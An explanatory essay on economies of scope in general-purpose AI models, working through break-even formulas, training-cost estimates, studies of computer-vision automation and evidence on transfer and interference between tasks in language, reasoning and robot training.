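# Economies of scope in general-purpose AI models and the commercial pressure toward generality

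## Economies of scope and general-purpose models: the basic ideas

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data and can perform many different tasks, with or without further training. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. The same model can correct a letter, look for errors in computer code and plan a holiday. A specialised system does one task or a small family of tasks, such as reading chest X-rays. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, say their mission is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) defines as the ability to perform any cognitive task that humans can.

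Companies may build general models partly because of cost. Training a large model is expensive, but the developer pays for it once and can then use the model for further tasks at little extra cost. A company selling specialised systems would have to build a separate one for each task. So even if narrow systems could do every task that buyers want, one general model might be cheaper, and competing companies would then have a reason to build it whether or not anyone values generality for its own sake. This claim differs from the argument that economic growth requires machines able to do nearly every task. If this claim is right, relying on narrow AI, as some propose, would be more expensive for companies.

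The subtraction test, a thought experiment from online debate about AGI, compares a general model with a set of separate narrow models that together have all its capabilities, such as mathematics, long projects, research and office work. If nothing would be lost by using the set instead, then "generality" is only a short name for the list of capabilities. Most defences of generality are weak here because they amount to naming another capability, such as adapting to a new situation or applying a lesson from one field to another, which the narrow set already has by assumption.

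Cost could still be a reason to choose one option over the other, because the test only makes them equal in what they can do. Which is cheaper to build and run is a question of fact, and the answer could go either way. A small specialised model often costs less to run than a large general one, and training a model on many things at once can make it worse at some of them.

### Scope and scale

Economists have a name for the saving at issue. John Panzar and Robert Willig coined the term "economies of scope" in the 1970s, and Panzar and Willig (1981), in *Economies of scope*, gave the idea an article of its own. Economies of scope exist when producing several things together costs less than producing each separately. Let C(x, y) stand for the cost of producing a quantity x of one good together with a quantity y of another, C(x, 0) for the cost of the first good alone, and C(0, y) for the cost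 of the second alone. The condition is then:

C(x, y) < C(x, 0) + C(0, y)

The usual measure of the effect, which Mintz (1980), in *A Note on Multiproduct Economies of Scale and Economies of Scope*, takes from Willig, divides the saving by the joint cost:

S = [C(x, 0) + C(0, y) − C(x, y)] / C(x, y)

A positive S means economies of scope. A negative S means diseconomies of scope: the two goods are cheaper to make apart.

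A hypothetical bakery shows how this differs from economies of scale. Suppose an oven costs 100 a day to rent, each loaf costs 1 in flour and labour, and each pie costs 2. A hundred loaves then cost 200, or 2 apiece, while two hundred cost 300, or 1.50 apiece. This is an economy of scale, because total cost rises more slowly than output of the same product. If the baker instead makes a hundred loaves in the morning and a hundred pies in the afternoon, the day costs 100 for the oven, 100 for the bread and 200 for the pies, or 400 in all. Separate bread and pie bakeries would cost 200 and 300, or 500 together. The saving of 100 is an economy of scope, because it comes from making two products with one oven rather than more of one product. S is 100/400, or 0.25.

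According to a microeconomics textbook from Macmillan, a firm can have economies of scope at one level of output of each good and may lose them at another. If a bakery's oven is full of bread all day, for example, pies need a second oven, and the bakery no longer saves money by sharing one.

With three or more products, Mintz distinguishes two kinds of economies of scope, and the distinction matters a good deal for AI. Economies of scope are "strong" if making everything together is cheaper than making each product alone, and "incremental" if making everything together is cheaper than splitting off one product and making the rest together. A firm can have the first without the second. In Mintz's numerical example, one unit of each of three products costs a total of 3 if three specialist firms make them, and 2⅔ if one firm makes any two and another makes the third. The cost of making all three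 together depends on a parameter that measures how much the products interfere with one another. If the parameter is 0.8, the joint cost is 2.8, so one firm making everything is cheaper than three specialists but more expensive than two firms dividing the products between them.

At a milder setting of 0.625, the cheapest arrangement is one firm making everything, at a cost of 2.625. But if every output doubles, that firm's cost rises to 7, compared with 4⅔ for a two-product firm plus a specialist and 6 for three specialists.

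A general AI model may well cost less than a hundred specialised systems, but some of the hundred tasks may still be cheaper to split off. Whether each task belongs in the general model therefore needs separate evidence.

### The sharable input

The bakery saves money because both products use the same oven. Koh and Raval (2025), in *Economies of Scope from Shared Inputs*, credit Panzar and Willig with the general result that wherever there are economies of scope, several lines of production share inputs. Their examples are equipment that can make more than one product, knowledge of one product that lowers the cost of a related one, a management team that oversees several lines, and advertising for a common brand.

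Some inputs are easier to share between products than others. An oven can bake pies only when it is not baking bread, whereas a recipe is fully sharable because any number of bakers can follow it at once. Nehring and Puppe, in *Modelling Cost Complementarities in Terms of Joint Production*, use the term "public inputs" for inputs that can serve a second product without being used up by the first, and give the car maker BMW as an example. To build any car at all, BMW pays a firm-wide overhead. It also pays to develop each product line, such as the 5-series, to design each model within that line, such as the 525td, and to build each car. A second 525td adds only the cost of building it. The first 528i also adds a design cost, but no further overhead or 5-series development cost.

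A shared input does not guarantee a large saving. Koh and Raval studied large American manufacturers of the 1970s, using a government survey that asked firms which costs belonged to one line of business and which to the firm as a whole. Two-thirds of the firms reported shared capital and shared management. When Koh and Raval simulated halving these shared inputs, the average firm's revenue fell by only 3.4%. The loss was 2.3% for firms with two or three lines of business and 4.0% for those with ten or more, so sharing was only slightly more valuable to broader firms. Whether AI differs from ordinary manufacturing in this respect depends on what share of the work must be done separately for each task.

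### How one model comes to serve many tasks

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, a long list of numbers that determine what it outputs for a given input. Four terms describe what developers and users do with the weights.

**Pretraining** produces the first usable weights. The developer trains the model to predict missing or following pieces of a very large body of text, images or other data, adjusting the weights a little after each attempt. Nobody has to label the data for a particular purpose. *A Survey on Foundation Models for Personalized Federated Intelligence* (2025) describes the result as general features and knowledge that give later training a good starting point.

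**Fine-tuning** is further training of the same weights on a smaller body of data chosen for some purpose. In an example from Korinek and Vipra, a hospital could fine-tune GPT-4 on its own treatment records. Fine-tuning takes less time, data and computing power than pretraining, but it can take a lot of human labour because people may have to label the data or rate the model's answers. Developers often add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well.

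**Prompting** adapts a model without training, so its weights don't change. The user writes instructions into the input, perhaps with a few worked examples. Where this is enough, adapting the model to a new task may require little more than writing and testing a page of text.

**Inference** is running the trained model on an input to get an output. Each use takes chip time and electricity, so the cost recurs with every query, regardless of how much the model cost to train.

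Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of the business in nearly the same way. Pretraining is a large fixed cost, fine-tuning a smaller fixed cost for each area of application, and inference a low cost per use. Pretraining corresponds to BMW's overhead, fine-tuning to designing a new car model, and inference to building one more car.

They then conclude that high fixed costs and low costs per use give economies of scale, and that being able to adapt one model to many areas of application gives economies of scope, which they expect to be very large. The two are easily confused, and AI researchers add to the confusion by also using "scale" for the size of a model or a training run. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) attributes new models of this kind to industry's pursuit of economies of scale and to computer science researchers' tendency towards abstraction. But economies of scale give no reason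 to make a model general, since a company could train a model only to translate and spread the training cost over billions of translations. Generality saves money only if a second kind of task can use the same training.

The weights make this possible. They are a computer file, so using them to summarise a contract does not wear them out or make them less available for checking code, and copying them costs very little compared with producing them. Korinek and Vipra therefore call pretrained models non-rivalrous, an economist's term for goods that one person can use without leaving less for others. But while a chip is working on the contract, the capacity it is using is not available for the code. Different uses therefore share the cost of training the model but not the cost of running it, so a general model can have a cost advantage in training and a disadvantage in running. *Validity Is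 What You Need* notes that companies building products on top of large models have an incentive to depend on them as little as they can, because the models are expensive to run.

Several tasks can share one pretrained model even if each task runs on its own copy. *FMplex* (2026), a paper on running such models efficiently, calls this "task sharing". Its example is MOMENT, a model of time series (measurements taken over time, such as a patient's pulse), which can classify a series, forecast it and detect anomalies in it. A developer could sell those as three narrow products and still have paid for pretraining only once. The cost argument therefore favours general models, and whether the products built on them are also general is a separate commercial choice.

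### Three meanings of "general"

People call an AI system general for at least three different reasons, and the cost argument does not bear on all of them equally.

An AI system can be general in the breadth of its knowledge or in the range of tasks it serves. Researchers use the term "foundation model" for roughly what this text calls a general-purpose model, and *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) identifies the breadth of what such models learn during pretraining, not size alone, as their defining feature. Broad knowledge and a wide range of tasks usually occur together, but not always. MOMENT serves several tasks, though its knowledge is limited to time series. A shop's customer-service assistant may run on a model trained on much of the internet but be set up to answer questions about deliveries.

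The remaining sense is broad autonomy. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without human direction, and even a narrow system can have a lot of it. A program that trades shares in fractions of a second acts without anyone approving each trade, though it can do nothing else. A chatbot that answers questions on every subject but waits for each question has great breadth and little autonomy. Everyday usage blurs this distinction. *Validity Is What You Need* observes that products built on large models aim at "general" use and thereby suggest "general" intelligence. That suggestion can easily lead people to imagine a machine that pursues its own projects.

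The cost argument applies directly to broad knowledge and a broad range of tasks. Pretraining provides the knowledge, and the developer spreads the cost of training over the tasks. The argument gives no comparable reason for autonomy, because a thousand tasks can share the same weights just as well when a person starts each task and checks the result. Anyone who thinks that commercial pressure also favours autonomous systems needs a further argument. It might begin with the wages a buyer saves when nobody has to supervise the work, which would lower the buyer's labour costs rather than the developer's training costs.

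## Spreading one training cost over many tasks

Suppose a company needs AI systems for n different tasks. It can build a specialised system for each one, or it can train a single general-purpose model and adapt that model to each task in turn. Three quantities decide which costs less: the stand-alone cost s of building one specialised system, the shared training cost F of the general model, and the adaptation cost a, which is the further cost of making the general model good enough at one task. The two bills are:

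n specialised systems: n × s

one general model, adapted to n tasks: F + n × a

Each task that the company gives to the general model saves it s − a, and those savings have to repay F. The general model is therefore cheaper when:

n > F / (s − a)

If adapting the model costs as much as building a specialised system, it saves nothing per task, and no number of tasks can recover the training cost. The formula leaves out running costs, which can change the answer for a heavily used system.

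In a hypothetical case where F = 1,000, a = 1 and s = 50, all in millions of dollars, F / (s − a) is 1,000/49, or about 20.4, so the general model becomes cheaper at the twenty-first task.

| Number of tasks | Specialised systems ($ millions, hypothetical) | One general model ($ millions, hypothetical) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 500 | 1,010 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1,020 |
| 21 | 1,050 | 1,021 |
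| 100 | 5,000 | 1,100 |

At 100 tasks, the general model costs 11 per task, of which 10 is the task's share of the training cost. S, the saving divided by the joint cost, is 3,900/1,100, or about 3.5, compared with 0.25 for the bakery that sold bread and pies from one oven.

The break-even point is sensitive to the inputs. Doubling F to 2,000 raises it from 21 tasks to 41. At the original F, raising a from 1 to 40 increases it to 100, because each task then saves only 10. Real tasks also differ in cost, and a few expensive ones can justify the whole training cost. Two tasks with stand-alone costs of 600 each would justify training the general model even without the other ninety-eight.

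### A trillion dollars per task

A hypothetical example from online debate in 2023 applies this reasoning to the whole economy. In it, building a separate system to automate any one task, such as translation, box stacking or driving, would cost $1 trillion. Companies could instead spend $999 billion once on general intelligence and then $1 billion adapting it to each task.

For one task, a separate system and the general model each cost $1 trillion. For two tasks, separate systems cost $2 trillion and the general model costs $1.001 trillion. The formula gives a break-even point of 999/(1,000 − 1) = 1 task, so the general model is cheaper from the second task onwards.

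This follows from assuming that the general model costs no more than a single specialised system. In the smaller example above, it costs twenty times as much. Both sets of figures are invented, and both favour the general model at a hundred tasks. But a company with fifteen tasks would find the general model cheaper under this assumption and more expensive in the smaller example.

The assumption is reasonable for some kinds of work. Running a company takes so many abilities that a system built only for that job might need nearly everything a general model has, but a system built to stack boxes probably wouldn't. Settling the matter requires measuring the ratio F / (s − a) and comparing it with the number of tasks that buyers will pay for. It isn't enough to observe that general models spread their costs, because any large fixed cost can be spread over enough tasks.

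The 2023 example also suggests that a general model could make automation arrive more suddenly. Companies using separate systems would automate the most profitable tasks first and the rest over many years. With the general model, they would automate almost nothing until someone had spent the $999 billion, after which every remaining task would cost a thousandth of what it had before. The change would be more gradual if each generation of models could serve more tasks than the one before.

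### After the developer has paid for training

A company can use the break-even formula to decide whether to train a general model. Once it has trained one, it cannot recover F by leaving the model idle, so its next decision depends only on a.

Suppose a developer expects revenue from programming help to cover the training cost F of 1,000, and trains the model for that reason. A hospital supplier then asks for a system that sorts incoming referrals. The developer can adapt its model for 1, so a rival building a specialised system would have to spend less than 1 to have a lower cost. If the developer still had to pay F, the rival could spend up to 1,001 and compete.

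The same reasoning applies to tasks that could never have justified a general model on their own. If a specialised system for each task cost 5, a company would need more than 250 such tasks before training the general model made sense. But once the model exists, adapting it to another task costs only 1, so the company may use it even if a narrow system would do the task perfectly well.

Mintz distinguishes between strong and incremental economies of scope. With ten tasks, ten specialised systems cost 500 and the general model costs 1,010, so there are no strong economies of scope. But if the company uses the general model for nine tasks and builds a specialised system for the tenth, the total rises from 1,010 to 1,059. So there are incremental economies without strong ones, the reverse of Mintz's own example. In this simple model, F cancels out of the incremental comparison, and a task belongs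 with the general model whenever s is greater than a.

Buyers compare prices, however, and the developer has to recover F from somebody. It might charge the hospital supplier 40 for something that cost it 1, but a specialist who can build the system for 30 would then get the business. The developer could in turn undercut the specialist, since it gains from a sale at any price above 1. Korinek and Vipra reported in November 2024 that many observers thought the leading laboratories' prices barely covered their variable costs. They compared the market to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit. Prices that low make it hard for specialists to compete, but they also contribute almost nothing to F, which leaves developers without the income to pay it again when they train their next model.

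The specialist also may not have to train from scratch. Meta released its Llama models for other companies to download, modify and run, with a restriction for those with more than 700 million monthly users. Korinek and Vipra point out that releasing a pretrained model encourages others to build on it. A specialist that starts from such a model has a stand-alone cost much closer to a, so the owner of a rival general model has little cost advantage over it on that task. The specialised product still depends on training that many tasks share, but the company selling it did not pay for that training.

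### How large the shared training cost is

Korinek and Vipra distinguish three costs. Pretraining corresponds to *F*, fine-tuning for each area of application corresponds to *a*, and the cost of each use corresponds to running cost. They cite an estimate of $130 million for the computing used to pretrain Gemini Ultra, a 2023 Google model, but say only that fine-tuning costs much less and that exact figures are hard to obtain.

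Estimates of F have been rising for a decade. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. For GPT-4 and Gemini, the largest expenses were chips and staff. The growth estimate covers 45 models and includes hardware depreciation and the energy used during the final training run, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry.

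A chart by Dror Poleg, using the same organisation's data up to July 2026, shows the most expensive training run costing roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. The record was under a million dollars ten years ago and is now in the hundreds of millions. These figures are uncertain and cover only some models. The computation used in training has grown faster than its cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the growth at five times a year for frontier language models, and chips have been getting cheaper per unit of computation.

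If F grows by a factor of 2.4 a year while s and a stay the same, the break-even point grows at the same rate. In the worked example, it would rise from 21 tasks to 49 after one year and 118 after two. Rising training costs therefore make a general model harder to justify unless it can also serve more tasks, or unless buyers start to demand quality that specialised systems can reach only at higher cost.

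The final training run is also only part of what a developer must spend before it has a model to adapt. Korinek and Vipra warn that estimates of this kind usually leave out the trial runs a developer needs to reach a workable design. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data rather than to final runs. It compared press reports of OpenAI's total spending on computing that year with its own estimates of the final runs behind the models that OpenAI published or released between April 2024 and March 2025.

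In early 2026 two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending as they prepared to sell shares to the public. Epoch AI found that final training runs took less than half of the computing budget at both companies, too. Most of the research spending belongs in F, because a developer needs the research whether the model will serve one task or a thousand. Some of the research will also help with later models, so it is hard to say what any single model cost.

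Epoch AI, relying on reporting by the technology news outlet The Information, puts Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training models. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That figure covers all computing, so it is only an upper limit on what OpenAI could spend on computing for training.

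With F at $4.1 billion and the hypothetical s = 50 and a = 1, the formula gives a break-even of 84 tasks. With s = 5, it gives 1,025. Neither number is a forecast, because a year's training bill covers more than one model and nobody has measured s across the economy. But at current spending, the break-even point depends heavily on whether a typical specialised system costs $5 million or $50 million, a question the trillion-dollar example avoided by assumption.

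### Minimum viable scale

Unusually detailed estimates of adaptation costs are available for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which visual tasks American businesses could profitably automate with AI. From O*NET, a United States government database of nearly 20,000 work tasks, they manually selected 414 tasks in non-farm businesses that a vision system might do, such as interpreting medical scans or inspecting products for defects. They then surveyed people familiar with the jobs, asking how accurate the work had to be and what it would cost to gather more data.

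The study used the answers to estimate the cost of fine-tuning an existing vision model until it matched a competent worker, then maintaining and running it for five years. It compared that cost with the pay of the people now doing the task.

Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled makes up about 6% of a baker's duties, so a camera system that did this would save the bakery about $14,000 a year. Their main estimate of the engineering cost is $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. They also considered a "bare-bones" version, in which data and computing are free and a small team costs $165,000 for the set-up and $122,840 a year afterwards. Even then, annual maintenance would cost more than eight times what the bakery saves each year.

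In the study, the "minimum viable scale" is the size of deployment at which AI and human labour cost the same on average. For the bakery, the bare-bones system costs about $720,000 over five years at the study's 5% discount rate and replaces about $65,000 of wages at each site, so roughly a dozen bakeries of this size would have to share it. At the full engineering cost, about 44 would have to share it, even without counting data or computing costs.

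Most American firms are in the bakery's position. If each firm had to commission its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for only 23% of the wages paid for vision tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The share would rise to 88% if one system did each task for the entire country, and sharing systems within industry groups would achieve most of that gain. The bare-bones assumptions raise the firm-by-firm figure only to 49%, because so much visual work consists of small tasks scattered across small employers.

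The absolute figures in these results are now mostly of historical interest. The engineering costs came from a 2021 case study, the computing prices from 2023, and the assumed size of the vision model from a network published in 2014. The study also assumed that a firm either automates a task completely or leaves it alone.

Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, dropped that restriction. In their model, a firm chooses how accurate its system should be and keeps people for whatever the system cannot do reliably. Good accuracy is fairly cheap but near-perfect accuracy is very expensive, so stopping short of full automation is often more profitable. When each firm had its own system, they found it worthwhile to automate 10.8% of visual work, measured by pay (8.4% through partial automation and 2.4% through full automation). The total rose to 96.7%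 when all the firms in an industry group shared a system, and to 99.6% with one system for the whole economy.

The 10.8% is not directly comparable with the earlier 23%, because Li and colleagues count only the part of each task that depends on sight. They reused Svanberg and colleagues' costs for engineers, data and computing, and ran their survey in late 2023. The jump when firms share is similar in size under both methods. Even in the economy-wide case, vision systems would still account for less than 4% of all American pay.

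This jump is an economy of scale, so it is not evidence for general models. The spoilage checker does the same job for one bakery or for thousands, and no system takes on a second task in either calculation. A company that sold only spoilage checkers could capture the entire gain. Svanberg and colleagues mention a diamond-classification tool as a real example of a service that several firms might share.

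The economy of scope comes from the cost of pretraining, F, which neither study counts among the firms' costs. Both assume that a pretrained model is already available to fine-tune. If the same model helps to inspect bread, diamonds and X-rays, those tasks share F. The studies therefore measure a and the number of customers over which a supplier would have to spread it, but they provide no evidence on how many different tasks it takes to recover F.

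### The last mile

The vision estimates provide a first check on whether a is small. Five years of engineering and maintenance cost about $0.7 million in the bare-bones case and $2.9 million in the main one, excluding data and computing. The hypothetical a of $1 million is therefore realistic for one installation of a vision system, and both estimates are tiny compared with a training cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

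But each firm that buys AI usually has to fit it to its own products, records and procedures. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the team behind the 2024 vision study, calls this customisation the "last mile" and argues that off-the-shelf general models do not remove the need for it. Svanberg and colleagues describe a maker of industrial parts that wanted to identify broken components from customers' photographs. No developer of a general model was likely to have enough pictures of the firm's proprietary parts for the model to label them correctly.

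Korinek and Vipra are more optimistic because a company adapting a model to its own business usually has the relevant data already and doesn't need to buy it. Both observations can be true, since the parts maker may have its catalogue and still have to photograph thousands of components and pay people to label them. Many visual tasks have also never been recorded on camera.

Firms that adopt a model also bear costs that never appear in the developer's accounts. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes a tool at Morgan Stanley that produces a meeting summary, a draft email to the client and updated records within about forty seconds of a conversation. This work used to take half an hour. The tool depends on data pipelines that satisfy regulators, procedures for controlling the risk of errors, searchable document stores and a group of specialists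 who oversee it all. A chatbot at Klarna, a payments company, handled 2.3 million customer conversations in one month, about as many as 700 employees could have managed, and it also relies on supporting systems that customers never see.

Hasan and colleagues argue that general models shift complexity from the user to infrastructure, compliance and specialised staff. Their framework is conceptual, so their cases show that these costs exist but not how large they are. Their account also gives reason to expect some savings. Older machine-learning projects needed people who understood both the statistics and the business, for example to work out by hand which behaviours predicted that a customer would leave. A model that takes instructions in ordinary language removes part of that work.

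These costs weaken the case for generality only to the extent that a specialised system would avoid them, and often it would not. A hospital has to protect patients' records and train its staff with either kind of system. In the worked example, suppose each of the 100 tasks has 100 customers, and each customer spends 0.5 on installation whichever system they buy. This adds 5,000 to both totals, so the specialised systems cost 10,000 and the general model 6,100. The difference is still 3,900, but S falls from about 3.5 to about 0.64. Heavy last-mile costs therefore don't change the general model's saving in dollars, but they make it a much smaller share of what buyers spend. Koh and Raval found something similar among manufacturers, where shared inputs mattered less than one would expect from how many there were.

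If the general model were harder to install, the specialised option could be cheaper. An extra 0.4 per customer for checking the general model's answers would add 4,000 to its total cost, slightly more than the whole saving. This is a realistic possibility for tasks where errors are costly, because a specialised system with a short, fixed list of outputs might well be easier to check.

Adaptation costs also vary with the difficulty of the task. Li and colleagues compared a task with two possible answers, such as defective or sound, with one that had 500. A small fine-tuning effort replaced 80% of the labour in the simple task and 35% in the complex one. With more data, more training and a larger model, the figures rose to 91% and 75%. Using a single value of a for every task is therefore a simplification. Adapting the model to some of the hundred tasks in the worked example would cost many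 times more than adapting it to others.

Svanberg and colleagues expected specialised vision models to survive partly because progress in general models might slow as training became more expensive. Progress in general models as a whole has not slowed. *Trends in AI* reports that the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models were introduced. The point about missing data has held up better, since a more capable model still cannot recognise a proprietary part it has never seen and nobody has described to it.

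Training costs may be easier to spread across tasks in language than in vision. Svanberg and colleagues noted that language models transfer more readily from one context to another, and that firms often hold large stores of text in emails, support chats and internal documents. Where transfer is strong enough, the cost of adapting a model to a task can shrink to that of writing a good prompt. They left open what fraction of language tasks need no fine-tuning at all. Adding another such task could cost the developer close to nothing, though the buyer may still have to connect the model to its records and check the results.

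## Transfer of skill between tasks

The break-even formula treats the adaptation cost a as a fixed number, but a depends on what the model has already learned. A model trained on a lot of ordinary text needs fewer examples to learn to write computer code than one that starts from random weights. This is an example of transfer, in which training on one task changes performance on another.

Transfer is a second source of economies of scope. Spreading a cost requires only an asset that several tasks can use, so the bakery saves money by using one oven for bread and pies even if baking bread teaches the baker nothing about pies. If the baker does learn something, he also needs fewer attempts to make the first good pie. In the cost model, spreading divides F among more tasks, while positive transfer lowers a or improves the result for the same a. Transfer can also be negative, meaning that adding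 a task makes the model worse at others.

### Measuring transfer in data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express transfer as an amount of data. They trained language models of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch and others had already learned from ordinary text. For each model in the second group, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. They called this amount the "effective data transferred", D_T, and found that a simple formula fits it when Python is scarce:

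D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_F is the number of Python characters used for fine-tuning, and N is roughly the number of weights in the model. The fitted constants for transfer from text to Python were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 142 million characters. Learning from text first was therefore worth about 470 times as much Python as the model saw. Hernandez and colleagues' graph puts the multiple nearer 1,000, so the formula is only a rough guide. Pretraining helps most where data for the task are scarce. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half and the multiple falls to about 72.

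A larger model also transfers more. In these experiments, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as using a hundred times more fine-tuning data, so a developer could spend more on F to reduce a.

Two of the results favour specialised training. When small models had plenty of Python to train on, those first trained on text performed worse than those trained from scratch, as if the earlier training had set the weights in a shape that was hard to change. Hernandez and colleagues called this "ossification" and left open whether it happens in large models. They also found that adding other programming languages to the pretraining data helped far less than training on Python itself.

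All of this concerned one target, Python, and one kind of training, predicting text. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a different formula, from a 2021 paper by Mikami and colleagues, in which the error after p units of pretraining and f units of fine-tuning is:

error = (G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

The exponents have their own values here. As p grows, the term with A shrinks towards zero but the term with G remains, and only more fine-tuning data can reduce it. G therefore measures the part of the task that general training cannot supply. It would be large for the manufacturer whose proprietary parts appear in no public photographs, and small for a task that resembles ordinary writing.

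### Reinforcement learning in one domain, tests in another

Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attribute the major recent gains in AI capability to increased computing for reinforcement learning. The method needs exercises that a program can mark, so developers started with mathematics and code. If practice at mathematics also improved legal drafting and bookkeeping, *a* would be low for all of these tasks.

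The evidence on whether skills transfer between tasks is mixed. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on one domain at a time and tested them on the others. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved substantially even when the training problems came from a different domain. Qwen-32B-Base, a model with 32 billion weights, also improved modestly in further domains, such as questions about tables. Domains that pretraining had covered thinly remained hard to improve without training on problems from those domains. The study suggests that reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, transfer comes mostly from pretraining, and the later training makes the resulting abilities usable.

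*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on logic puzzles but often made coding worse. Training on code raised scores on two standard coding tests, HumanEval and MBPP. It also improved a model that could already follow instructions on most other tests, except a number puzzle called CountDown. A base model sometimes did worse on other tests after training on code, partly because it had picked up the rigid format of code and answered in forms the marking program could not read, so some of the measured harm was a loss of formatting rather than skill.

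In a third experiment, reported in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learned to pick the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematical solutions made them better at choosing between programs, but training on programs did little for mathematics. Training on code also produced smaller gains on code itself, which the paper attributes in part to unreliable marking, since a faulty program can pass a short list of tests and a sound one can fail for trivial reasons. The weak transfer to mathematics may therefore partly reflect less effective training on code.

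*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that transfer also depends on the model. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, two models of similar size from Alibaba and Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on mathematics, coding, knowledge, planning and general ability. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many of the other tests one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not raise its scores on all the tests.

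The size of the effect also depends on how many attempts a model is allowed. The untrained Qwen model rarely succeeded on BoxNet, a reasoning task. Mathematics training raised its single-attempt success rate from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. Gemma also solved more BoxNet problems in 1,024 attempts, but its single-attempt score fell. The most common result across the tests, especially in mathematics, was a higher single-attempt score but fewer problems solved in 1,024 attempts.

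Cheng and colleagues then compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding problem, the original model's 16 answers used three approaches, but after training all 16 used binary search. They argue that practice at mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more likely everywhere. Performance on another task then improves if those strategies suit it, and declines if the task needs a strategy that training has made rare.

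Imitation carried a larger risk of losing existing skills. When Cheng and colleagues trained the same two models to copy 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen, which was copying a model from its own family, also lost a good deal of its earlier skill but improved on some knowledge and planning tests.

A higher mathematics score is therefore poor evidence of how well a model does any other task. The developer has to test the model on each task after each round of training and fix whatever has got worse, and that work adds to a.

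### One robot policy or sixteen

Robotics allows a direct comparison between pooled and separate training. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues started with π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They trained it further on between one and 144 tasks at once. Each task was to pick up a particular object in a particular simulated home. Before this training, the model succeeded about 30% of the time.

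On the tasks used in training, models that had practised a single task did slightly better on average than models that had practised many. With one of the methods, however, 16 separate runs took 2.9 times as many training steps as one run over all 16 tasks, for a similar improvement, so S is 1.9 if only training steps are counted. Both arrangements used the same number of practice attempts, so pooling the tasks saved computation but no robot time.

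The pooled models also improved, without further training, at tasks they had not been trained on. With enough variety in training, success rates rose by up to 58 percentage points for familiar objects in new scenes and by up to 39 points for new objects. Models trained on a single task got worse at picking up unfamiliar objects.

The gains depended on how similar the tasks were. Practice with spatulas seems to have helped with forks and knives, which need a similar grip, but practice with the same object in more scenes did little to help with new objects. The method with the highest overall scores left the robot far worse at picking up wine bottles than it had been before training. On LIBERO, a second set of simulated tasks that differ more from one another, Korniak and colleagues found forgetting without comparable gains. Imitating successful attempts generalised much less well than training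 a second network to judge which movements were likely to succeed. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

### Competition for capacity

If two tasks need the same weight to move in opposite directions during training, progress on one undoes progress on the other. Tasks can also compete for storage capacity, which is limited by the model's size. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) identifies these as the two causes of negative transfer and concludes that for high-stakes work such as medicine, developers should build the strongest specialist models they can and combine them where necessary. When a model is trained on competing tasks one after the other, later training overwrites what earlier training stored, which is called forgetting.

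The same paper interprets the popularity of models that send each query through only some of their weights as a sign that developers recognize the limits of sharing all weights across all tasks. This is a fair point about design, but a developer still trains such a model as one system and spreads its cost over every task, so the design keeps the cost advantage while reducing interference between tasks.

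Adding languages to a model one at a time is a good way to measure competition for capacity. According to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a model performs better in languages with little written text when it is also trained on related languages that have more. But if a model of fixed size is trained on too many languages, it gets worse at those with the most text, an effect researchers call the "curse of multilinguality".

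*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) examined transfer between languages using 774 training runs on models with 10 million to 8 billion weights. In one set of comparisons, a model trained on only one language processed 42 billion tokens, or word fragments. Longpre and colleagues then trained a second model on equal parts of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the first language as well as the first model did. The transfer score is zero if the second model needed 84 billion tokens, twice as many, and positive if it needed fewer.

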